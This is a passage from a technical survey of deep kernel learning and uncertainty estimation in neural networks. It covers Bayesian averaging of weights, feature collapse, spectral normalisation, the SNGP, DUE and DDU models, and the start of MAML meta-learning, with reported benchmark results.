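Ober and colleagues concluded that a fully Bayesian treatment prevents overfitting and combines the benefits of networks and GPs. The two datasets support different halves of that conclusion. On the faces, sampling greatly improved the results, but it helped the plain network just as much, and the remaining difference between 0.39 and 0.42 is within the standard errors. On CIFAR-10, the GP accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Sampled DKL did much better than the sampled network (log likelihood −1.11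 against −1.89) but only slightly better than ordinary DKL. A GP on a frozen network, fitted with batches of 500, did slightly better than sampled DKL, with a log likelihood of −1.07, an accuracy of 0.79 and the same ECE of 0.13.

The small gain on CIFAR-10 may be due to starting each SGLD run from an already trained network. The predictions of fifty samples drawn near one solution may differ much less than those of samples from the full posterior would.

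SGLD adds little computation to each training step, but it mainly increases memory use and prediction time. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so 50 copies occupy about two gigabytes, and each prediction takes 50 passes through the network instead of one. DKL then loses one of its main advantages over a full Bayesian neural network. In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues agree that full averaging could help but say it is computationally demanding, particularly with the exact marginal likelihood.

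### A small-data case from microscopy

The extra computation matters less when both the network and the dataset are small. In *Active learning in open experimental environments*, Ziatdinov, Liu and Kalinin (2022) used DKL to decide which of several microscope images best predicts a material property. They reasoned that a model trained on the most informative image should have the lowest uncertainty at locations not yet measured.

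They first tested this on 1,000 synthetic curves, each a noisy peak. The property to predict depended on the peak's position and width. A second, misleading channel contained the same peaks shifted sideways by random amounts. For 30 random choices of training data, they counted how often the correct channel had the lower uncertainty. DKL with HMC was the most reliable, especially with few training curves. An ensemble, which averages several DKL models trained from different random starts, was generally better than a single DKL model.

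The study then turned to recorded scans of a lead titanate film, starting with measurements at 1% of the locations and using the model to choose where to measure next. HMC and the ensemble, which takes less computation, selected the same image for each of two properties, and both choices made physical sense. HMC's uncertainty fell more smoothly and separated the candidate images more clearly. The study used the error bars only to rank images, which requires their order to be correct but not their size.

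### Dropout as a cheaper average

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages the outputs of several passes. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) interprets this as approximate inference in a deep GP, because training with dropout reduces the divergence between a simple distribution over the weights and the deep GP's posterior. In the simple distribution, each column of a weight matrix either takes its learned value or is zero, so only one copy of the weights has to be stored, but each prediction still takes several passes.

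Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, applied this to GP hybrids for images. They first measured how well existing hybrids were calibrated. With a deep residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, SV-DKL was overconfident and GPDNN underconfident, so putting a GP on top of the network had not made its probabilities reliable.

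Tran and colleagues' own model represents the GP by random features and applies dropout, at a rate of 0.5, to both the convolutional filters and the GP's weights. Across several training-set sizes, it had lower calibration and classification error and better log likelihood than the earlier hybrids. However, a convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout and no GP did about as well, and adding dropout to the convolutional layers of GPDNN improved its calibration too. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over the network's weights, and the GP seems to add little, much as in the face experiment with SGLD.

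In another test, they trained models on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, where a good model should be unsure. Their hybrid matched the dropout network. A GPDNN with a deeper network was confident about a large fraction of the letters, even though its last layer was a GP.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

Averaging over weights leaves the marginal likelihood itself unchanged. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, proposed changing the objective and still choosing a single value for each parameter. Their conditional marginal likelihood drops the first $m-1$ terms from the sum of successive predictions that makes up the log marginal likelihood:

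$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\theta) = \log p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\theta) - \log p(y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}\mid\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ includes the network weights. For GP regression, the right-hand side is the difference between two ordinary log marginal likelihoods, so it is no harder to differentiate. The result depends on the order of the data, but averaging over random orders can reduce this dependence.

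The dropped terms are the early predictions, which depend heavily on the prior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrated the effect of these terms with 100 noisy points from a curve made of nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three, giving every coefficient the same broad prior.

| | Three frequencies | Nine frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | 53.8 | 28.9 |
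| Conditional version, given 85 points | 11.5 | 28.9 |

The nine-frequency model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50, but its poor early predictions kept its marginal likelihood lower until it had seen about 297. Choosing a model by marginal likelihood would therefore lead to underfitting. GPs showed the same bias: on data drawn with a length-scale of 4, selecting by marginal likelihood gave length-scales that were too long on average, particularly with fewer than 20 points.

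Lotfi and colleagues then trained deep kernels on the conditional objective. This worked significantly better than training on the full marginal likelihood, with the largest gains on the smaller datasets. They attribute this pattern to the full marginal likelihood's underfitting bias, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

They do not expect the conditional marginal likelihood to eliminate overfitting, because training still fits the points it is meant to hold out. Achituve and colleagues had the same problem with their held-out objective. The conditional marginal likelihood can therefore improve on the full one and still leave the error bars too narrow.

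### Freezing the network

When a GP is fitted to the frozen features of an ordinary trained network, the weights are not trained with the marginal likelihood, so the features cannot change to increase the correlations between training points.

The benefit is clearest on images that the model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 500, Ober and colleagues measured the average log probability that each model gave to the correct label of its misclassified images. It was −10.8 for the plain network, −6.6 for DKL after joint training and −4.7 for the GP on frozen features, which was thus much less confident in its mistakes.

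Freezing the network does not undo earlier overfitting. The GP learns from the same examples the network has already fitted, so the targets look less noisy than they are. On UTKFace without augmentation, the frozen model's typical error was 0.08 standard deviations on training faces and 0.31 on test faces. With augmentation, which made the network fit the training faces less closely, the errors were 0.19 and 0.36. Augmentation also gave a much better test log likelihood, so the error bars improved even though the predictions became slightly less accurate.

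### Guiding the kernel with an infinitely wide network

Achituve and colleagues guided the training of the deep kernel with the uncertainty of a second model, the GP that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. As the layers of a randomly initialised network become infinitely wide, the distribution over the functions it computes becomes a GP whose kernel can be calculated directly. This GP has no trained weights that could overfit, but it also learns no features, and on real images it usually predicts less accurately than a trained network.

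In guided DKL, this GP supplies a target for the deep kernel's confidence. At each step, training splits the data at random into two parts. Both models predict each point of the second part from the first, and the loss for a point with target $y_*$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f_*)}\big[-\log p(y_*\mid f_*)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f_*)\,\Vert\,p(f_*)\big),$$

where $q$ is the deep kernel's prediction and $p$ the guide's. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises departures from the guide. A very large $\beta$ would make the deep kernel copy the guide. With $\beta = 1$, the best prediction is exactly what the guide would believe after seeing $y_*$ as well.

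If the noise variance is 0.1 and the guide's variance at a point is 0.01, the deep kernel's best prediction lies 9% of the way from the guide's mean to the observed target, with variance 0.009. Raising the guide's variance to 1 moves the best prediction to 91% of the way, with variance 0.09. The deep kernel can therefore fit targets far from the guide's mean where the guide's variance is high, but its own predictions there must also be more uncertain.

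Achituve and colleagues compared guided DKL with standard DKL and with the guide alone. On the Boston, Energy and Concrete regression datasets, guided DKL was comparable to the better of the other two methods on both error and log likelihood. They also trained on 50 to 800 examples from two larger regression datasets and CIFAR-10, where guided DKL was the best or close to it. On the CIFAR-10 subsets, its calibration was the best with 200 or more images and second best, after the guide, with fewer.

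The gains from guided DKL are smaller when data is plentiful. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, it reduced the ECE from 0.03 to 0.01 and raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.7%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.06. Calculating the guide's kernel for pairs of images takes a lot of computation, but it can be done once, before training. Predictions use only the deep kernel, so they are as fast as in standard DKL.

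### Amortised inference and kernel alignment

Amortised inference approximates the GP by training a function that produces a separate set of inducing points for each input, along with the approximate posterior there, instead of learning one set for the whole dataset. Training still maximises an ELBO. *Amortized Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that this can itself cause overfitting. A very deep network tends to squeeze its inputs into a smaller region and lose their relative positions, so the inducing points it produces become nearly redundant. The paper proposes generating each inducing point by an affine transformation, which is a linear map plus a shift. This proposal is for deep GPs, but the warning is relevant to DKL because the same loss of distances can occur in its deep network.

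Kernel alignment drops the GP objective entirely. Haule and Escudero (2026), in *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification*, compare two batches of $B$ labelled examples at a time. With two classes, the network's similarity matrix $S$ should match a target matrix $T$ that has 1 for pairs from the same class and −1 for pairs from different classes. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{B^2}\lVert S-T\rVert_F^2,$$

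the average squared difference between their entries. To classify a new input, the method takes a vote among labelled examples, weighted by similarity. The predictor is not a GP, although one version uses an exponential kernel on learned features, as DKL does.

For detecting sepsis from patients' vital signs, that version had an ECE of 0.229, compared with 0.262 for a version based on cosine similarity. But it was worse at separating the two classes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.804 against 0.848 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). An ECE of 0.229 is still large, and Haule and Escudero did not compare either version with ordinary DKL, so there is no evidence yet that alignment gives a deep kernel better error bars. There is also reason to doubt that it would, because with the exponential kernel two examples reach a similarity of 1 only if their features are identical, so the loss directly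 rewards mapping a whole class to a single point.

### Which change treats which fault

Several of these methods address different faults, so a user has to know which one is present. Averaging over network weights, freezing or using a guide can help when the features are overfitted. The conditional marginal likelihood is for models that are too simple because their early predictions were poor.

| Change | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves | Passes per prediction |
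|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the weights | overfitted features, and missing uncertainty about the weights | errors in the sampling itself | one per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | the same, with a cruder approximation | a poor match to the true posterior | several |
| Conditional marginal likelihood | underfitting on small datasets | overfitted features | one |
| Freezing the network | over-correlation caused by the marginal likelihood | overfitting from the network's own training | one |
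| Guided DKL | overconfidence at points held out during training | missing uncertainty about the weights | one |
| Kernel alignment | none shown so far for DKL | same-class features drawn together | one, plus comparisons with labelled examples |

HMC is computationally feasible with a few hundred points and a small network, which is also the setting where standard DKL overfits most. For a large image classifier, freezing the features takes the least computation, and on CIFAR-10 it did as well as sampling. Guided DKL has the best evidence among the methods that still train the features through the GP, though that evidence comes from the paper that introduced it.

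Like the marginal likelihood, these objectives don't directly control where the network places unfamiliar inputs. Averaging over weights helps with such inputs only if the sampled networks place them differently. If every sampled network places an unfamiliar photograph near the same training images, the averaged prediction is as overconfident as a single network's.

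## Feature collapse and networks that preserve distance

If a network gives an unfamiliar photograph the same features as a training photograph, a GP on those features gives both photographs the same mean and variance. A different base kernel or more inducing points can't help, because the network has already removed the difference between them. Nearly equal features lead to nearly equal means and variances, as in the earlier one-point example.

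van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, named this failure feature collapse and gave an example of how ordinary training allows it. Two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random errors. The most accurate classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) as routine. If $x_2$ is a patient's blood test, the model should raise an alarm. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, ignoring it is right. The training data do not settle which case applies.

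### Whether the training objective rewards collapse

In 2021 van Amersfoort and colleagues argued that the DKL objective actively encourages collapse. Their informal proof starts from the result of Ober and colleagues that the data-fit term equals $-n/2$ at the optimum:

1. With the data-fit term constant and the signal variance at its best value, training can improve the marginal likelihood only by lowering $\log\lvert\hat K+\hat\sigma_n^2 I\rvert$.
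2. If the network moves two training points to the same place in feature space, two rows of $\hat K$ become equal and its determinant falls to zero.
3. If the relative noise variance $\hat\sigma_n^2$ also shrinks towards zero, the log determinant goes to minus infinity and the marginal likelihood grows without limit.

They extend the argument to inducing points, because the ELBO approaches the log marginal likelihood as the number of inducing points grows. They add that, in practice, a network's limited capacity keeps the likelihood finite.

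The 2025 reply by Wilson and colleagues undermines the first step, because the best signal variance depends on the features and the targets. As in the earlier two-point example, merging two points helps only if their targets agree. Classification has many such pairs, since thousands of images share each label, although the exact formula applies only to Gaussian noise.

The proof also applies only to training points, not to unfamiliar inputs. A network that merges the features of all its training images of dogs may well discard the details that distinguish a fox, but the proof doesn't establish this. Collapse also isn't unique to DKL, since the 2020 paper found it in a classifier that has no marginal likelihood.

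### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The usual remedy is to require that the network roughly preserve distances. A mapping $g$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The left inequality prevents feature collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have features that are far apart. The right inequality keeps the mapping smooth, so that a tiny change to a photograph can't move its features far. Smoothness alone doesn't prevent collapse, because a network that gives every input the same features satisfies the right inequality for any $L_2$.

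For a GP with one training point and an RBF base kernel of variance 1, the left inequality guarantees that the posterior variance at input distance $D$ from that point is at least $1-\exp(-L_1^2D^2/\ell^2)$. With $L_1 = 0.5$ and $\ell = 1$, an input four units away keeps at least 98% of its prior variance. With $\ell = 4$, the guarantee drops to 22%. Training can therefore weaken the guarantee by increasing the length-scale, even if the network satisfies the condition.

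In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave a decision-theoretic reason for wanting such a model. The training data don't determine the labels of inputs from outside the training domain, so they looked for the prediction with the smallest worst-case error. It is a weighted average of the classifier's usual prediction and equal probabilities for all classes, where the weight on the usual prediction is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain. Estimating that probability requires a measure of distance from the training data. They therefore wanted an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance in feature space, and a network that preserves the distances between inputs.

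### Gradient penalties

The 2020 model of van Amersfoort and colleagues, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), has one centroid per class in feature space instead of a softmax. It computes an RBF similarity $K_c$ between an input's features and each centroid, predicts the most similar class, and reports high uncertainty if even that similarity is low. To prevent collapse, training adds the penalty

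$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c \big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2,$$

which discourages the summed similarity from responding too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input. A one-sided version that penalised only strong responses left patches of false confidence far from the data in a two-dimensional test.

The penalty does not enforce the left inequality, because it controls only one gradient and the features could still be insensitive to input changes in every direction perpendicular to it. The DUQ paper acknowledges that collapse remains mathematically possible and calls its explanation of the penalty's success speculative.

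Its experiments do show that the penalty helps on one fixed network. They measured how well the uncertainty of a model trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The score was the AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. It rose from 0.861 without the penalty to 0.927 with it, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906, so DUQ needed the penalty to beat it. The penalty also raised the time per training epoch from 27 to 103 seconds.

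*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports failed attempts to train DUQ on two larger problems, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It attributes the failures to the gradient penalty, which it replaces with spectral normalisation. In networks with residual connections, each block adds a correction $r(x)$ to its input $x$. Liu and colleagues argue against the penalty in these networks because forcing the gradient of $x + r(x)$ to have size 1 can push $r$ towards zero, so that the block returns its input almost unchanged.

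### Spectral normalisation with residual connections

Residual connections also offer a cheaper way to preserve distances. If a block computes $x + r(x)$, and $r$ changes any distance by a factor of at most $\alpha < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x+r(x)) - (x'+r(x'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Each block adds a correction to its input, and the correction changes too little between two inputs to cancel the difference between them. A stack of $B$ such blocks is bi-Lipschitz with $L_1 = (1-\alpha)^B$ and $L_2 = (1+\alpha)^B$.

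Spectral normalisation keeps $\alpha$ small. A weight matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, which power iteration estimates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. After each training step, if the estimate exceeds a chosen bound $c$, the algorithm scales the matrix down to bring the estimate to $c$. With $c = 0.95$, a matrix whose largest singular value is 4 is multiplied by about 0.24.

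The resulting guarantee is loose. For twelve blocks with $\alpha = 0.5$, a distance can shrink to 0.0002 of its original size or grow 130-fold. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it can shrink by a factor of about $4\times10^{15}$. Networks trained on photographs often have no guarantee at all, because tight bounds reduce accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the smallest bound that left accuracy largely intact, about 3, whereas the proof requires a bound below 1.

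Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each channel to a learned spread, can undo the constraint. It multiplies channel $i$ by $\gamma_i/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i}$, where $\gamma_i$ is a learned weight and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the channel's variance. In 15 trained networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that 95% of these multipliers exceeded 1 and some were as high as 12. Therefore, normalising only the convolutions, as Liu and colleagues did, leaves even the upper bound uncontrolled. The 2021 model also normalises the batch-normalisation weights.

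Reversible networks take a stricter approach, giving every layer an exact inverse so that no two inputs can share the same features. This also prevents the network from shrinking the image between layers, so memory use is very high. The DUQ paper reports that a reversible network worked well on two-dimensional data but did not achieve both strong accuracy and useful uncertainty on larger datasets.

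### SNGP

Liu and colleagues combined spectral normalisation with a GP in their spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It works as follows:

1. A residual network with spectral normalisation turns the input into features.
2. A fixed random layer turns these into 1,024 random Fourier features, which approximate an RBF kernel.
3. Each class has its own learned output weights $\boldsymbol\beta_k$ with a standard Gaussian prior. Ordinary minibatch training fits these weights and the network together on the usual classification loss.
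4. During the last epoch, the algorithm adds up a precision matrix for each class, $I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\boldsymbol\phi_i\boldsymbol\phi_i^\top$, where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $i$ and $\boldsymbol\phi_i$ holds its random features. The inverse is the Laplace approximation to the covariance of $\boldsymbol\beta_k$.
5. For a new input, the model computes a mean and variance for each class score, draws ten samples of the scores, and averages the softmax probabilities.

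Sampling happens after the network, so each prediction needs only one pass through it. Because SNGP uses random features, it has the shrinking variance described earlier.

Liu and colleagues also tested each half of the model separately on the same network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR, where 1 is perfect) for detecting two kinds of unfamiliar image, and the prediction time in milliseconds per image.

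| | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| GP only | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |

Neither component reduced calibration error on its own, but together they nearly halved it on corrupted images. Results were similar for text. When the language model BERT sorted requests to a chatbot, the AUROC for detecting requests outside the chatbot's services was 0.941 with the GP alone and 0.969 with SNGP.

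### DUE and the house-number test

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), a 2021 model by van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the random features with inducing points. Its residual network applies spectral normalisation to both the convolutions and the batch normalisation layers, and each class has its own GP on the network's 640 features. Training maximises the ELBO over all the parameters jointly, with a normalisation step before each minibatch. To classify an image, DUE draws 32 samples of the GP values, averages their softmax probabilities, and uses the entropy of the average as its measure of uncertainty.

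In their main experiment, they trained two older deep-kernel classifiers on CIFAR-10, with and without the constraint, and tested whether they could use the classifiers' uncertainty to detect SVHN images. GPDNN with the constraint and the new training procedure is the same model as DUE.

| | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
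| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN / DUE | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

Unconstrained SV-DKL did no better than chance, although it classified familiar images well. GPDNN did much better on the same type of network, perhaps because each of its GPs receives the whole feature vector.

However, the comparison changes the architecture along with the constraint. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, a plain network without residual connections, and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. Other results on the Wide ResNet suggest that much of the gain came from the architecture:

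| Model on a Wide ResNet | AUROC | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.932 | 1 |
| DUQ | 0.940 | 3.5 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 1 |
| DUE | 0.958 | 1 |
| SV-DKL, constrained | 0.959 | 2 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.967 | 5 |

An ordinary network with no GP and no constraint already scores 0.932. The missing comparison is an unconstrained deep kernel on the Wide ResNet.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner comparison with a simpler model, DDU. They trained an ordinary softmax classifier, then fitted one Gaussian to each class's features and treated low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The table gives the AUROC of this density for two networks, each with and without spectral normalisation (SN).

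| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | VGG-16 | VGG-16, SN | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.866 | 0.864 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.781 | 0.831 |

Changing the architecture helped in every row. Spectral normalisation did almost nothing without residual connections, as the theory predicts, and its benefit with them ranged from 0 to 0.05. These figures are for a density rather than a GP. Together with the SNGP ablation, they still suggest that the constraint has an effect, though a much smaller one than the jump from 0.498 to 0.959.

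They also cast doubt on how much the GP adds. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDU's AUROC of 0.979 matched that of an ensemble of five (0.977). SNGP scored 0.940 in the same tests, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.944. Mukhoti and colleagues did not test DUE. DDU did poorly on the harder task of separating ImageNet from ImageNet-O, a set of difficult unfamiliar images. Its AUROC there was 0.594 with a ResNet-50, against 0.507 for softmax entropy.

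### Deferring treatment decisions to an expert

van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on a regression problem from medicine. The model predicts how much a treatment would change one person's outcome, using about 750 records derived from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), for which the true effects are known. It predicts the outcome with and without treatment, takes the difference as the effect, and uses the variance of that difference as the uncertainty. If few similar people received the treatment, or few went without it, the variance should be high and the case should go to an expert.

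They removed a fixed share of cases, either at random or by highest uncertainty, and measured the RMSE on the rest over 1,000 trials. In the shifted version of the data, the test cases are less like the training cases. TARNet is a standard neural network for this task, and DKLITE is an earlier method based on DKL.

| | IHDP, 10% at random | IHDP, 10% by uncertainty | Shifted, 50% at random | Shifted, 50% by uncertainty |
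|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKLITE | 1.74 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| TARNet with dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column. Its uncertainty was also the most useful on the original data, where deferring the uncertain cases cut its error by 47%, compared with about a third for the ensemble. On the shifted data, deferral cut error by 36% for DUE and 45% for TARNet with dropout, so DUE's lead there came from better predictions, not from better choices of which cases to defer. The comparison did not include DUE without spectral normalisation, so its contribution is unknown.

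### Downsampling and the meaning of distance

Image networks shrink the picture between layers, which violates the lower bound. In a standard ResNet, some skip connections contain a convolution that uses only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch, so changing the other three pixels doesn't affect the skip path. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced that convolution with an average over the patch, which responds to all four pixels but still can't distinguish two patches with the same average.

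No network that maps inputs continuously into fewer dimensions can avoid feature collapse completely, because it must send some different inputs to the same point. DUE, for example, maps a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers to a feature vector of 640. The lower bound on distances can therefore hold only on a smaller set of inputs, such as realistic photographs. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that large reductions in dimension can approximately preserve distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list downsampling as DUE's main limitation and say that DUE's uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

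Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to the chosen distance between inputs, which for spectral normalisation is the Euclidean distance between pixel values. By this measure, shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change it more than replacing a small object in it. Liu and colleagues argue that the two inequalities together usually make the features preserve meaningful distances, because the upper one limits the response to trivial changes and the lower one preserves the response to important ones. But both inequalities use the same distance, so they set the same limits on the response to a trivial change and to an important one of the same size.

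### The critique by Postels and colleagues

Detecting house numbers among animals and vehicles is easier than noticing that a familiar scene has become foggy. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested single-pass methods on gradual changes of this kind. They again used AUROC, this time to measure how well the uncertainty separated a model's correct predictions from its mistakes. The first two columns cover corrupted photographs. The other two cover labelling every pixel in street scenes, using either corrupted photographs (Cityscapes) or simulated driving with changing daylight and rain (CARLA).

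| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU was worse than plain softmax entropy everywhere, and worse than chance on the driving scenes. DUQ scored 0.773 on CIFAR-10 and failed to train on CIFAR-100 and Cityscapes. Postels and colleagues describe SNGP as the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax entropy, although it only tied on CARLA. They attribute SNGP's better results to its use of predicted class probabilities to estimate uncertainty, whereas DDU uses the features alone. They left out DUE because they expected it to add little to what SNGP showed. DUE also uses the predicted probabilities, so it may share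 SNGP's advantage, but they did not test this.

They also varied the strength of the constraint. If preserving distances produces good uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should improve them, up to a point. On rotated handwritten digits, they found no clear positive relation between the constraint's strength and the quality of the uncertainty estimates for any of the distance-preserving methods. For DUQ, a stronger penalty was correlated with worse results (−0.83). They suggest this is because Euclidean distance means little for images.

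Part of the disagreement is about what the uncertainty is for. A smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 may closely resemble the training data and still be easy to misclassify. Its epistemic uncertainty is low but its aleatoric uncertainty is high, so a density in feature space can't be used to detect the ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues use the density only to detect unfamiliar inputs, and use softmax entropy to identify ambiguous ones. In one test, they selected digits to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while selecting by softmax entropy never got above about 50%.

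*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, likewise treats distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important, and notes that SNGP's averaged prediction combines them. This helps explain why DDU ranks mistakes badly and SNGP does better, but not why strengthening the constraint had so little effect.

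### Use in 2026

These methods remain in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, includes DDU with spectral normalisation and DUQ with a gradient penalty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, presents the same two as its feature-space methods for epistemic uncertainty and recommends them because they need only one network.

Researchers now also use the constraint in deep kernels to reduce overfitting. In *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a small residual network with spectral normalisation to build a deep kernel model that predicts thousands of related quantities at once, such as temperatures at many places. They compared it with the same model without the normalisation. The table gives the average negative log likelihood on test data (lower is better) over ten runs, with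 standard deviations.

| Dataset | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity (EEG) | 4.109 ± 2.141 | 0.814 ± 0.310 |
| Robot arm | 0.112 ± 0.856 | −0.485 ± 0.01 |
| Air temperature, random gaps | −1.401 ± 0.13 | −1.564 ± 0.03 |
| Air temperature, block gaps | −0.895 ± 0.85 | −1.503 ± 0.03 |
| Sea temperature | −0.400 ± 0.08 | −0.439 ± 0.01 |

The constraint improved the average on all five tests and made the results much more consistent between runs. This comparison keeps the architecture fixed, unlike the one between VGG-19 and the Wide ResNet.

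The best bound varied widely, from 1.0 on the robot arm, where both 0.1 and 1.5 did worse, to 0.005 on the EEG data, which has only 256 time steps. With about five layers, a bound of 0.005 lets the network stretch any distance by at most 2.5%, so the deep kernel is very close to an ordinary kernel on the inputs. Removing the network gave 1.153 ± 0.437 on the EEG data, compared with 0.814 ± 0.310 for the constrained network. Most of the improvement over the unconstrained model therefore came from restricting the network rather than from the features it learned.

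## Replacing the inner loop of meta-learning with a Gaussian process

Five labelled examples are too few to train a neural network from scratch, so few-shot learning first trains a model on many related tasks. Each task has a support set, the few labelled examples available for learning it, and a query set, the examples to predict. In a "5-way 1-shot" classification task, the support set contains one labelled image from each of five classes, and the query set contains other images from the same classes. During training, the model uses the labels of both sets. At test time, it gets new tasks, with classes that did not appear in training, and only the support labels. Regression tasks work the same way, except that each task has its own function instead of its own classes.

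### MAML's two loops

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method for this problem, usually called MAML. It looks for initial network weights $\mathbf{w}$ from which one or a few gradient steps on a support set lead to good predictions on the query set. Let $L_t^{S}$ and $L_t^{Q}$ be the network's losses on the support and query sets of task $t$. The inner loop adapts the weights to one task, here with a single step of size $\alpha$:

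$$\mathbf{w}_t' = \mathbf{w} - \alpha\,\nabla L_t^{S}(\mathbf{w}).$$

The outer loop then changes the initial weights to reduce $\sum_t L_t^{Q}(\mathbf{w}_t')$, the query loss after adaptation. By the chain rule, each task contributes the gradient

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}\, L_t^{Q}(\mathbf{w}_t') = (I-\alpha H_t)\,\nabla L_t^{Q}(\mathbf{w}_t'),$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. Finn and colleagues call this a gradient through a gradient, because the outer loop differentiates a step that already contains a derivative. It requires an extra backward pass through the network.

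With several inner steps, the outer gradient contains one such factor for each step. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the support loss has a constant curvature of 250 in some direction. Each step then multiplies the gradient in that direction by −1.5, and five steps multiply it by −7.6. If the curvature is 90, each step multiplies it by 0.1, and five steps multiply it by 0.00001. The outer gradient is therefore amplified in some directions and almost zero in others.

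Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018), in *How to train your MAML*, attribute much of MAML's instability to this repeated multiplication. In their illustration, training became erratic for two of three random starts. Their improved version adds up the query losses from every inner step instead of using only the last, and ignores second derivatives for the first 50 epochs. With these and other changes, all three starts converged.

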